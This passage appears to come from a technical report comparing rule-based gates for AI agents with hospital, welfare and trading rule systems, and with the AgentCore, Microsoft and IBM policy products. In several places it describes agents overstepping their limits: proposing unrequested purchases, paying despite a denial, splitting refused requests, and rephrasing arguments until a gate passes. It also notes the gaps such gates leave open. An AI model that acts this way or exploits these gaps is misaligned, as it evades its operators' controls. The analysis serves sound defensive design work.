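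*Identifying Challenges in Business Rules Management Implementations regarding the Elicitation, Design* (Smit, Zoet and Versendaal, 2018) lists another 28 challenges that arise earlier, when organisations collect, design and write their rules. Many institutions also used different processes, so *A Business Rules Management Reference Process for the Dutch Government* (Smit and Zoet, 2017) proposed a shared one.

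These studies rely on what experts said, so they don't show how many wrong decisions the problems caused. The tools have also improved since 2014, the year before DMN appeared. Better software can reduce manual checking, but it doesn't supply test cases for a law that has just changed or give lawyers more time to read the rules.

### Testing after business staff edit a rule

Suppose the shop's manager extends the refund period from 30 to 45 days and edits the table herself. The limit appears in three rows. If she changes only row 1, a $60 refund on a 40-day-old order matches both row 1, which allows it, and row 4, which denies it. An automatic check finds this overlap, and it finds nothing wrong once she has changed all three rows.

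She still has to decide what the results should be and test for them. Useful test cases include orders that are exactly 45 and 46 days old, and gold customers, who have their own limit. Replaying last month's requests is of limited help, because customers with 40-day-old orders may not have asked for refunds when the website promised only 30 days. The Dutch experts had the same problem with last year's cases, since the errors they most wanted to find were where the new law differed from the old.

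The agent's prompt may also contain the old limit. If the manager forgets to update it, the agent may turn away a customer with a 40-day-old order without ever proposing a refund. The gate then receives no call, so its log doesn't show the mistake. Finding it requires a test conversation with the agent.

In a traditional software project, programmers or testers would do much of this work before releasing the change. With an easy editor, the manager doesn't have to wait for a programmer, but the organisation has to assign the testing to someone else. Otherwise the manager can deploy an untested refund policy within minutes.

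### People writing permission rules for an AI agent

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people outside the software industry could protect themselves by writing rules for an agent. The 113 participants, all US residents, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks, such as booking a requested ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond those tasks, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

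One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a language model allowed eight harmless actions and sent ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. The third group first wrote four standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approved each action | Model screened actions | Wrote standing rules |
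|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the participant was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The people who wrote rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. The difference between them and the people who approved each action was statistically significant, but their difference from the model-screened group was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan also added participants to the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment. Among the randomly assigned participants, only 16 wrote rules, but the differences were similar or slightly larger.

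Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left those decisions until runtime. They chose "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 245 unrequested actions in this group, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 run. Participants decided the remaining 199 themselves and approved 133 of them.

The broad categories explain part of this. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the lounge pass, but also the ride that the user wanted. That doesn't explain why 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for private information, which none of the assigned tasks required. They may have done so because they could not know what would come up that day.

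It is less clear why the rule writers approved more actions when asked. Their approval rate excludes anyone whose rule had already decided the action. People who chose "never" may have been stricter in general, so excluding them could have raised the rate. That cannot explain the whole difference, because the share of actions blocked was also lower, and that figure includes everyone. The rule writers may have felt that their rules had already filtered out the dangerous actions, but the experiment did not test this.

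Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control, so the confidence an organisation's staff have in a set of rules isn't good evidence that the rules work.

The experiment took about eleven minutes, and no participant risked real money or data. A compliance officer would have more time, a written policy to follow and a wider choice of rules. Still, "ask a human" in the shop's refund table leaves the decision open in the same way, and its value depends on how carefully the employee reads each request. Yan suggests that software could propose narrower rules after repeated approvals, such as one that allows messages to a single recipient. People would need to check these proposals too. Brigham and colleagues' system, Janus, turns a single decision into a broader rule, and their tests with simulated users showed that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one.

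A plain-language rule also has to be linked to the right tools. In the main experiment, Yan had fixed the category of every action beforehand. In a separate test, a language model assigned tools to categories from their names, descriptions and input formats. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each type of action, the rules missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped because the model had mislabelled them. Asking the user about uncertain cases reduced this to 11%, but raised the share of other tools that the system stopped or queried unnecessarily from 4% to 7%. The test set deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the error rate may be lower in ordinary use. Rereading a rule such as "never delete anything" would not reveal these errors, because they are in the list of tools the rule covers.

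## Case reports of rule systems failing in health care, welfare and trading

The "never" rules in Yan's test failed from the start because the list of tools they covered was wrong. Other rules work for years and then stop because somebody changes the data they depend on. A short experiment can't show such delayed failures, but hospitals, welfare agencies and banks have run rule systems for long periods, and investigators have reconstructed some of the failures in detail. These systems did not govern AI agents, but they all applied explicit rules automatically to a changing stream of cases.

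### A drug code that changed

Many hospitals use clinical decision support, software that applies rules to a patient's electronic record and alerts the clinician when a rule matches. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) investigated four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston.

One rule concerned amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats that often disturbs the thyroid gland. If a patient had taken amiodarone for at least a year without a thyroid test in the past year, an alert suggested ordering one. The rule identified the drug by its internal code, 40. In November 2009 the code changed to 7099, and nobody updated the rule.

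The change had no visible effect for the first year. Patients already taking amiodarone kept the old code in their records, so the alert still appeared for them. New patients had the new code, but the alert wouldn't have applied to them until they had taken the drug for a year. After that, the number of alerts fell slowly as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and patients with the new code replaced them.

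In February 2013, more than three years after the change, the alert failed to appear for several test patients while one of the researchers was demonstrating it. Staff repaired the rule the next day. The researchers estimated from the alert's normal rate that it should have appeared 33,293 times during the malfunction. It appeared 23,519 times, a shortfall of 9,774. One patient can trigger the same alert repeatedly, so the number of patients affected was probably smaller. The study doesn't report whether any of them was harmed.

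The rule's medical content stayed correct, but one of its inputs was wrong. A doctor comparing the rule with the hospital's guideline would have found the mistake only by also knowing that new prescriptions no longer used the number 40. Nobody found the problem through the logs either, although the researchers later used them to measure it.

A gate can fail in the same way. Suppose the shop prohibits refunds on orders marked "final sale" and then renames that mark "clearance". The prohibition no longer matches anything, so the gate allows the refunds without raising an error. If a precondition relied on a mark that was renamed, the gate would instead block refunds, and customers would soon complain.

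### An accidental edit and a broken audit log

After this discovery, the researchers plotted the daily counts of all 201 active alerts. Massachusetts law requires regular lead testing of children, and one of the alerts reminded clinicians to order a lead test for two-year-olds. That alert had stopped in 2009 and resumed in 2011, while similar alerts for children aged one, three and four had continued normally.

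Staff were supposed to record every rule change by hand in a separate database, but it listed no changes to this rule since 2006. The record system also kept an automatic audit log that few people knew about. The log showed several edits around the time the rule stopped working, but a software fault made them impossible to reconstruct. The researchers had old backup tapes restored and compared the rule before and after it stopped working.

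Somebody had added two conditions to the alert's rule, one on the patient's sex and one on smoking status, without choosing values for either. The software treated both conditions as false, so the alert could never appear. Wright and colleagues estimate that 176,708 alerts failed to appear over 850 days. Somebody later removed the conditions, again without recording the change.

The researchers suspect that an engineer had meant to edit a different rule. If so, any tests would have covered that other rule, because nobody routinely retested rules that were not supposed to change. This time the fault was in the rule itself, and both change logs failed. A simple daily count of the alerts was enough to reveal the problem.

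The other two failures produced too many alerts. After a software upgrade, the system produced about 859,000 excess alerts, including reminders for mammograms and cholesterol tests in the record of a healthy two-month-old boy. In the other case, a service that sorts drugs into classes malfunctioned after a server restart and classified no drugs as antiplatelets, a class that includes aspirin. A rule then suggested antiplatelets for heart patients already taking them, which caused about 69,600 excess alerts in 19 days.

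Users reported both problems almost immediately. But the empty drug class set off extra alerts only because this rule looked for patients who lacked such a drug. With the same empty class, a rule that warned against combining two antiplatelet drugs would have stopped issuing alerts.

### Malfunctions at other hospitals

To find out whether other hospitals had similar problems, the researchers surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors responsible for clinical software, through an association's mailing list. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction and 19 had at least one a year. Eighteen named software upgrades as a cause, the same number named changes to codes or data fields, and 12 named rules switched on or off by mistake.

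Twenty-four respondents had learned of malfunctions from users, while only nine had found any through ongoing testing. Relying on users is a weakness because they readily report many wrong alerts but seldom notice a missing one. Eighteen respondents had little or no confidence that their procedures would catch every malfunction before it reached users.

The survey can't establish how common malfunctions are, because people with a bad experience may have been more likely to answer, and the researchers describe the sample as unrepresentative. Later studies show that the Boston failures were not limited to one hospital's home-made system. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, found the same patterns across organisations and record systems, including malfunctions after codes were updated.

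*Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine malfunctions involving the route by which a patient takes a drug, such as by mouth or on the skin. Some produced unnecessary alerts and others suppressed necessary ones. A common cause was a code list that included routes by which the drug does not act on the whole body.

### Alerts that clinicians dismiss

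Most clinical alerts are advisory, so even a correct one has no effect if the clinician overrides it, meaning dismisses it and continues with the order. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) combined studies of alerts about drugs that may interact harmfully. Clinicians overrode 79.8% of these alerts on average, with rates in individual studies from 55.4% to 95.7%. An earlier review of 16 articles, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), reported a rate of 90%.

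A doctor may reasonably dismiss a warning about two drugs that a patient has taken together for years, so these rates don't show that clinicians are careless. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, too wide a range for a useful average. The reasons clinicians gave explained little, since a common one was "Will monitor".

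Alert fatigue is the tendency to dismiss alerts regardless of their content after seeing too many irrelevant ones. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 earlier reviews and found that only three reported whether overrides were appropriate. They recommend measuring fatigue as a significant and lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. This requires someone to judge which responses were appropriate, and an ordinary override log doesn't include that judgment.

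The shop would have the same difficulty with refunds that the gate sends to an employee. If the employee approved 90% of them, the approval log would not show whether the table was holding too many harmless requests or the employee had stopped reading them.

### Colorado's incorrect benefit rules

In Colorado, the faulty rules calculated the decision itself. The Colorado Benefits Management System (CBMS) determines who qualifies for food stamps, Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and other benefits. The state introduced it in September 2004, according to *Electronic Benefits Transfer System*, an audit by the US agriculture department's inspector general. County employees enter an applicant's details, the system applies its decision tables, and the employees review the result and issue the final decision.

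The legal scholar Citron, in *Technological Due Process* (2008), reports that programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into CBMS between September 2004 and April 2007. Her evidence comes largely from the notes that accompanied corrections to the decision tables, so errors that the state had not yet found are missing from the count. Some of the rules departed plainly from the law:

| What the encoded rule did | What the law required |
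|---|---|
| Applied income and asset limits to Medicaid for patients with breast or cervical cancer | Neither federal nor state law authorised these limits |
| Denied Medicaid to pregnant women who were "not in an approved facility" | Federal law had no such condition |
| Stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems | Colorado law prohibited this unless a court had found misuse of food stamps |
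| Rejected telephone bills as a household expense for food stamps | Federal rules allowed the expense |
| Gave food stamps to college students who worked too little | Federal law required 20 hours of work a week |

The errors therefore favored some applicants, such as the students, and harmed others, such as the cancer patients. Citron writes that CBMS made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and benefit calculations in this period. State auditors reported in 2006 that 72% of sampled food stamp applications and 41% of sampled Medicaid cases contained at least one error.

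Those percentages cannot measure the faulty rules alone, because employees may also have entered the wrong data. Such mistakes would have been easy to make in the system the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026) describes, where one moderately complex application could take 80 screens and employees copied data from one to another by hand. Colorado repaid $9.4 million to the U.S. Department of Agriculture in 2008 for errors in processing food stamps.

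Colorado's CBMS also went into service with little testing. The contractor did not check whether the encoded rules matched the policy, and the state extended the system to every county after a 20-day trial in a few of them, so the rules were often first tested on real applicants. In the experiments on translating policies, researchers found many mistakes by comparing rules with the policy clauses they encoded or replaying them over past cases.

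Known errors sometimes went uncorrected for a long time. A newspaper reported the problem with cancer patients in May 2005, but it was not corrected until March 2007. In the meantime, employees entered invented data to make the system produce the right result. Officials published 5,943 pages of instructions for working around its faults. Such workarounds may have helped individual applicants, but they also put false information into the records.

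Citron attributes part of the failure to automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer and stop looking for contrary evidence. She argues that employee review may therefore add little protection. This is plausible, but the invented data shows that some employees recognised wrong results and had no proper way to correct them. An organisation can train staff to be more sceptical, but staff also need the authority and tools to act on their doubts.

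Florida's benefits system failed because it omitted a case, not because a rule was wrong. In 2005, its online application form had no option for relatives applying on a child's behalf, although state law allowed them to. The form was the only way to apply, and employees couldn't override it. These relatives couldn't submit an application, so the system recorded no denials for them.

### Benefit decisions without an audit trail

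CBMS did not record which facts and rules had led to each decision. Some notices said only that the system had denied eligibility. One family received 71 conflicting notices about its Medicaid in six months.

Citron shows the effect with a hypothetical woman of 60 who loses her apartment, stays with her sister for two weeks and then lives on the street. Federal law counts her as homeless, because a temporary stay of up to 90 days in someone else's home doesn't change her status. Being classed as homeless could increase her food stamps. If CBMS does not class her that way, the employee may have entered the stay with her sister incorrectly, or a faulty rule may exclude anyone who has stayed with relatives. The answer to the question of whether she was a "beggar" may also have affected the result, although no law required the question.

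Without a record of the inputs and the matching row, neither the woman nor the employee can tell which explanation is right. The remedy depends on the explanation, because a hearing about her own case can correct a wrong fact but would leave a wrong rule in place for everyone else. Citron argues that such a rule amounts to a new policy made by programmers, without the public consultation that the law would normally require.

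The decision tables were always explicit, and a specialist could have compared them with the statutes. This did little to help applicants, who could not see the tables or find out which row had applied to them.

Problems with CBMS continued long after Citron's article. Deloitte has maintained the system since 2018. *Reform the Colorado Benefits Management System* (2025), by the antipoverty group Colorado Center on Law and Policy, describes several faults, including a coding fault that left a pregnant client without cover for at least two months. This is a single case from an organisation that campaigns for reform, so it doesn't show how CBMS performs overall.

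### Citigroup's $444 billion order

Citigroup's case is closer to a gate because it involved limits that a person could not override. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), fined the bank's London trading company about £62 million in total. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) reconstruct the events almost minute by minute.

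On 2 May 2022, a trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

One field on the screen normally showed the value of the basket. That morning an outside price feed was unavailable, and the software used –1 as the price. The field therefore displayed –58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields showed the correct value, but the trader checked only this one.

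The system then applied hard limits, which cancelled an order, and soft limits, which produced a warning that the trader could dismiss. Both kinds appeared in a single pop-up with 711 messages, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 of the messages were hard blocks. The trader dismissed all the soft warnings without scrolling through the list.

One soft limit set a $100 million threshold for the total value of a basket. It produced a warning, but because of the missing prices, the warning was only that the software could not find the total. A final confirmation screen then showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

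| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket that the trader created | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard limits | 58 | $248 billion |
| Sent on after the trader dismissed the warnings | 291 | $196 billion |
| Rejected on arrival in the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended by automatic controls during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Shares actually sold | parts of 283 orders | $1.4 billion |

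The trading system was designed to spread the sales over the day, which limited the damage before the trader cancelled the basket about 14 minutes later. Many of the suspended orders had already been partly filled. A broad index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

### The missing basket limit

The hard limits applied to each order in the basket separately, cancelling any worth more than $2 billion or for more than 200 million shares. Hundreds of smaller orders could still pass, however large their total, just as the refund table allowed five refunds of $90.

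Citigroup's London desk had no hard limit on the total value of a basket. The equivalent desk in New York had used one since May 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022. The FCA concludes that the same limit in London would have cancelled the entire basket. Citigroup added it eleven days after the incident. A second hard limit compared an order's size with the stock's usual daily trading volume, but it covered only orders that took a different route to the market. The FCA finds that this limit would also have stopped the whole basket if it had applied.

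Some of the existing limits were too loose. One control suspended sales of a stock when its price had moved too far since the order began. Staff had raised its threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it afterwards. On the day of the incident, the control suspended only eight orders. Citigroup later restored the 5% threshold and lowered the $2 billion limit to $250 million.

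The people monitoring the orders did not stop them either. The usual team was on leave, and another desk had taken over eight minutes before the order. Trading software sent 284 alerts about unusually large orders, but the covering desk didn't pass them on. Its staff phoned other desks and read news services to find out why the market was falling. Software used by a separate monitoring team filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and that team sent an email about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the basket. The trader found the mistake by noticing an unexpected position on a risk screen.

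The incident combined a wrong input, a missing price, a gap in coverage and a poor human response. The records let the regulators trace the orders through each system, but did almost nothing to stop the sales because the staff who received the alerts did not act on them.

The PRA also found that Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time and never followed an order through all of them. The PRA had repeatedly warned Citigroup about its trading controls, and an incident in 2018 had exposed a related weakness. In that incident, Citigroup had to buy and sell about 3.5 million shares at the same moment for a client. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit for a single order.

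Staff saw the rejected purchase and split it into two smaller orders. The first, for two million shares, went through before the market closed, but nobody had noticed that the exchange had also rejected the matching sale. The unbalanced purchase pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. Splitting the order was a sensible response to the rejection staff had seen, but their monitoring software did not link the purchase to the sale, so they could not see that one without the other would be harmful.

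### How often rules fail and how often they prevent harm

Investigators wrote about these cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases can't show how often rule systems fail. Citron calls Colorado a worst case, though she adds that less dramatic distortions may be more likely to stay hidden. Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many rules were in use and how many cases they handled, and searching for errors that nobody had reported. The Boston researchers came closest when they plotted all 201 alerts, but a graph reveals only failures that change how often an alert fires, so it can miss a rule that has been wrong since its first day.

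Successes are even harder to count. If London had used the New York limit, the system would have cancelled the $444 billion basket, the trader would probably have corrected the figure, and the regulators would have had no incident to investigate.

Medicine has some controlled studies, which can measure prevented harm. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) found eight that compared care with and without alerts about drug interactions, covering 43,413 patients. The alerts modestly changed what doctors prescribed but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they targeted (odds ratio 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.56 to 1.34). An odds ratio below 1 means fewer harmful interactions with alerts, so the results are compatible with a substantial benefit, no benefit or some harm.

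*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) found more favourable results for prescribing alerts in general. Alerts improved prescribing in 58 of 69 studies, and patients did better in 7 of the 10 studies that measured their outcomes. These counts give small studies the same weight as large ones, and the review covered more kinds of alert than Holbrook and colleagues did. Both reviews suggest that alerts can change what doctors prescribe, but there is much less evidence that patients benefit.

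### Comparing these systems with a gate for an AI agent

A gate is exposed to the same input problems because it also relies on codes, price feeds and classification services that other teams maintain. A change in any of them can disable a correct rule. A gate can also lack the limit that was missing at Citigroup, and an agent can split a refused request into smaller ones faster than a trader could.

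The evidence on overrides is less relevant to ordinary refusals, because an agent cannot dismiss a gate's denial the way a doctor can dismiss an alert. It is more relevant to the "ask a human" verdict, where an employee may approve calls as readily as the trader dismissed 646 soft warnings. A gate could require a separate decision for each call, but the employee might still approve calls without reading them.

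The effects of a wrong rule also differ between systems. In Colorado, the rules calculated who received benefits, so an error could directly deny someone medical care. If a gate wrongly blocks a refund, an employee may still be able to pay the customer another way, provided the organisation has kept one. If a rule wrongly allows a refund, the agent's model may still not propose it. Likewise, a doctor who receives no alert may still remember the thyroid test, but neither the model nor the doctor's memory is a reliable safeguard.

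County employees in Colorado got around faulty rules by entering false data, and an agent might also change its arguments until a call passes. A gate that takes its facts from reliable records limits this, but it also removes the workaround that let the employees help people whom a faulty rule had excluded.

An organisation can use a gate's log to help find silent failures by plotting how often each rule applies, as the Boston researchers did with their alerts. A sudden drop to zero would be easy to spot, but a slow decline like the amiodarone alert's would be much harder to distinguish from an ordinary change in the agent's work.

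Regular test calls could help detect slow declines. The shop could create a test order that its rules should stop the agent from refunding, propose the refund every day and check that the gate blocks it. But the test order has to get its data the same way new orders do. At the Boston hospital, a stored test patient with the old drug code would have kept triggering the alert while the rule missed patients who had started the drug more recently.

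## Rule layers in commercial AI agent platforms

An organisation no longer has to build its own gate, because AWS offers one as a cloud service and Microsoft publishes another as free software. Companies that have sold business rule systems for decades have also connected their products to agents, but mostly by offering a decision table as a tool that the agent may call. Such a table gives consistent answers but has no effect unless the agent calls it.

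### Amazon's gateway

AgentCore is Amazon's service for running agents. Its Gateway component relays requests between agents and tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting the two. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes an add-on that works outside the agent's code and checks every request through a gateway against Cedar policies before the tool runs.

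Once a team attaches a policy engine, the gateway blocks every call by default, according to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*. Permit policies allow calls to particular tools under particular conditions, and a forbid policy overrides any permit. The policies apply only to calls that go through the gateway.

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives a rule that permits a call to the refund tool if the signed-in user is John and the amount is less than $500. The requirement printed above the rule is "$500 or less", so the rule blocks a refund of exactly $500, which the requirement allows. Cedar's solver could find this mismatch only if somebody also wrote the requirement as a policy to compare with the rule.

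The rule's username comes from a login token, which the model can't alter, but the model writes the amount into the tool call. This is harmless because the tool pays the same amount that the gate checked. Another of Amazon's examples is riskier. It forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date but takes that date from the tool call. If a customer gives a false date and the model copies it, the gate allows the refund.

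When an agent requests the list of tools, the gateway also leaves out any that the current policies would always deny. This should prevent some pointless calls. If the agent gets an omitted tool's name elsewhere and calls it, the gateway still refuses the call.

AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains how a team can test a new policy without enforcing it. The engine evaluates the log-only policy on every live request and records the result, but only active policies determine whether the call runs. The most useful measure is the number of "decision flips", requests where the new policy would have changed the decision. If the shop tested its $80 refund limit this way, each flip would be a refund between $80 and $100 that the existing policies had allowed.

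The engine tests each log-only policy separately against the active ones, which can mislead a team that plans to introduce several together. Suppose the shop wants to permit store credit but forbid amounts above $50. The forbid policy produces no flips when tested alone, because the gateway already denies all store credit. The permit policy's flips include large amounts that the forbid policy would stop. If the gateway has hidden the store-credit tool, the agent might not propose any such calls.

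A second switch puts a whole gateway into log-only mode and overrides the settings of individual policies. Every policy can therefore be listed as active while none blocks anything, so an auditor has to check both settings.

AWS sends a record of each enforcement decision to CloudWatch, its monitoring service. If a developer also turns on tracing, the traces show which log-only policies matched a request and which would have changed the result.

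### Microsoft's toolkit and its portable manifest

Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (April 2026) presents seven software packages for controlling agents, including ones for identity, emergency shutdown and reliability. The policy engine intercepts each action before it runs and accepts rules in Rego, Cedar or YAML, a plain text format for settings. Developers install the toolkit in the agent's own program through hooks that agent frameworks such as LangChain already provide, which takes less work than setting up a separate gateway. But whether the toolkit meets Schneider's condition that the monitored program must not be able to alter the monitor depends on how well developers isolate the agent, especially if it can run code.

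In June 2026, Microsoft added the Agent Control Specification. The company argues that existing policy engines evaluate structured requests well but don't define when an agent's program should call them or what data it should send. Each team had to write the code connecting its agent to the policy engine, and rewrite it for every agent framework.

The specification puts these choices into a manifest, a text file that lists the policies, the tools and the points where each policy applies. A policy can apply at eight points: at startup, on user input, before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, before the final reply, and at shutdown.

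Microsoft gives the example of an email agent that must not write to outsiders. The manifest sets a Rego policy to run before a tool call. When the agent tries to email an outside address, its host program sends a snapshot of the situation to the specification's software. That software extracts the call's arguments, converts them to a standard form and passes them to the Rego engine, which returns "deny". The host must then block the email. The same manifest produces the same verdict whether the host is written in Python or JavaScript, which is what Microsoft means by "portable".

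Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* lists five verdicts. "Allow" and "deny" work as usual, "warn" lets the action proceed with a warning, and "transform" replaces some of the content, for instance to remove private data. "Escalate" corresponds to "ask a human" in the refund table, and the host must block the call if no approver is available. The specification's software also denies the action if it encounters an error, the opposite of what Reddy and colleagues chose for their airline gates. Amazon's gateway only allows or denies, so a shop using it would have to arrange human review of a $250 refund some other way.

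A check before the final reply could catch an agent that wrongly promises a refund, which a gate on tool calls cannot do, but someone still has to supply a test for wrong promises. The manifest can name "annotators", such as classifiers or language models, whose results the policy uses. Microsoft calls the software deterministic, but it guarantees the same verdict for the same manifest and snapshot only if these outside components also return the same results.

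The software stores nothing between checks, so the host has to include everything relevant in the snapshot. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that may post to Slack until it has read a confidential document. A policy can block the later post only if the host has recorded that the agent read the document. It can stop the fifth $90 refund on one order only if the host has added up the earlier four.

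Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* states that the toolkit, by itself, does not recognise when individually permitted actions form a harmful sequence. It also does not detect invented content in a permitted call, or planted instructions that have corrupted the agent's reasoning. The launch article says the toolkit addresses all ten risks on a list by OWASP, a software security organisation. Given these limits, the toolkit has some feature for each risk but does not necessarily prevent it.

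### Decision tables that an agent may choose to call

IBM added agent support to ODM, its main rule system, in December 2025. *ODM 9.5.0.1 integrates with decision assistant and delivers many enhancements* (Viaud, 2025) describes an MCP server that lets agents use selected ODM decision services. IBM also lists an MCP server for Decision Intelligence, its newer rule product, and describes both servers as ways to "invoke" decision services.

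*Exposing IBM Decision Intelligence as an MCP Server for Microsoft Copilot Studio* (Moutaa, 2026) describes a small example in which a decision service takes a person's name, the temperature, a rain forecast and whether there is a storm alert. A user types that Jamie faces a cold day with a storm alert, the model fills in the four inputs, and the rules return advice to stay at home. The model chooses whether to call the rules and what inputs to send. *BAMOE meets Agentic AI* (Amer, 2025), which announces a similar server for IBM's DMN-based product, warns that results can vary with the model because different agents may interpret inputs or invoke tools differently.

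Suppose the shop offers its refund table to the agent in this way, alongside a refund tool that pays any refund the agent requests. The customer with the 45-day-old headset order asks for her $250 back. The agent might issue the refund without consulting the table. It might enter the order's age as 14 days because she said "about two weeks", and receive "ask a human" instead of "deny". It might receive "deny" and pay anyway, or check one order and refund another. In all these cases the table is correct and its log shows no errors, but the refund tool pays without checking the table's answer.

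The shop can make the rules binding without changing a row of the table. It has to arrange for ordinary software to evaluate the table whenever the agent tries to pay:

| Where the table sits | What starts it | Can the agent pay without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Among the agent's tools | The model's choice | Yes |
| Inside the refund tool | Every refund call | Not through that tool |
| In a gate | Every call to a bound tool | Not through the gate |
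| At a fixed step in a business process | The process software | Not if payment is a later step |

AWS objects to the second arrangement because rules scattered across many tools are hard to audit, but a shared decision service that each tool must call would avoid much of that problem. Camunda (2026), a process software vendor, promotes the last arrangement, in which a process diagram sets the order of work, DMN tables supply "decision guardrails", and people step in at chosen points.

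Vendors' descriptions often leave unclear how their platforms enforce rules on agents. In Decisions' *Setting Up MCP Servers as tools for AI Agents*, an agent uses a tool "if the LLM selects" it. Decisions also advertises truth tables that set boundaries "no prompt injection or model drift can override". Both statements can be true of the same product, because a workflow can run a table after the agent has finished. But a table that is only on the agent's list of tools doesn't set such a boundary, because the LLM may not select it. Progress Software's *Govern AI Decisions with Explicit Business Rules* says that AI outputs are checked against rules before they become actions, but doesn't explain what intercepts them.

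IBM does sell an interception mechanism, separate from these decision services. In *Implement agent guardrails with watsonx Orchestrate plug-ins*, Azraq and Joubert explain that agents choose whether to call tools, while plug-ins run automatically before the agent reads a message and after it finishes. Plug-ins do not run between a proposed tool call and its execution. The sample plug-in is Python code that masks credit card numbers, but it recognises only numbers written as four groups separated by spaces. It would miss hyphenated numbers unless a developer extended the pattern, as Azraq and Joubert suggest.

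Some products also use the word "policy" for advice to the model. *Introducing CUGA Policies*, by Marreed, Adi and colleagues, describes five types of policy for the CUGA agent, two of which only add guidance to the prompt or to tool descriptions. Another type ends a conversation when the user's request matches certain keywords or a described intention. One sample rule looks for "delete", "remove" and "erase", so it would end the conversation after "don't delete anything" but not after "get rid of the old records". A fourth type holds a tool call for human approval, but the sample rule for bulk emails is set to approve the call automatically after 300 seconds.

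### Comparison with business rule systems

Amazon's and Microsoft's products intercept calls, which a BRMS by itself does not. A BRMS offers more to the people who maintain the rules:

| Feature | Business rule system | AgentCore Policy | Agent Control Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions | Repository with a history of changes | A policy can keep its identifier when its text changes | Text files that a team can store in version control |
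| Trying out a change | Simulation on past cases | Log-only mode on live requests | A new rule can return "warn" instead of "deny" |
| Finding errors | Search for gaps and overlaps in tables | Search for conflicting, redundant or ineffective policies | Depends on the policy language |
| Editing | Tables and restricted English | Cedar, or English that a model translates into Cedar | Manifest plus policies in Rego or Cedar |
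| Decision log | Inputs, rules and result, if tracing is on | Verdicts, and matching policies in traces | Verdicts and policy identifiers, without tool arguments by default |

An auditor can't always tell from a policy's identifier which version of the policy applied. In one of Amazon's examples, a team changes a filter's threshold from 0.7 to 0.65 while the policy keeps its name and identifier. If a log entry recorded only the identifier, the team would need a dated copy of each version to tell which threshold applied. IBM's DMN-based server has a different versioning problem because, according to Amer, it doesn't pick up changes to the underlying services until somebody restarts it.

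Log-only mode uses agents' current requests, so the team doesn't have to find suitable past cases. However, the team has to wait for those requests to arrive, whereas ODM can process a year of old cases in one run and report totals such as the money paid out.

Amazon's search for errors has no exact equivalent to finding a gap in a decision table, where no rule covers a given input. Cedar denies any request that no policy permits, so a forgotten permit looks the same as a deliberate refusal.

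The main attraction for people who don't program is writing policies in English. In AgentCore, a model drafts Cedar policies from a description. Software then checks that they refer to real tools and arguments, and Cedar's solver looks for logical errors. AWS says this process significantly improves accuracy, but gives no figures. Classmethod's *Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a hands-on test from December 2025. The tester asked for order information to be viewable but not editable and got suitable permit and forbid policies. The tester found the feature convenient for first drafts but was unsure how much it could handle.

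Someone still has to check that the Cedar text means what its author intended. AWS says auditors without a technical background can understand these policies, and its bulk discount example is fairly readable, though still code. Authors can also skip the checks, at least in part, since a sample command in the AWS documentation includes the setting IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS.

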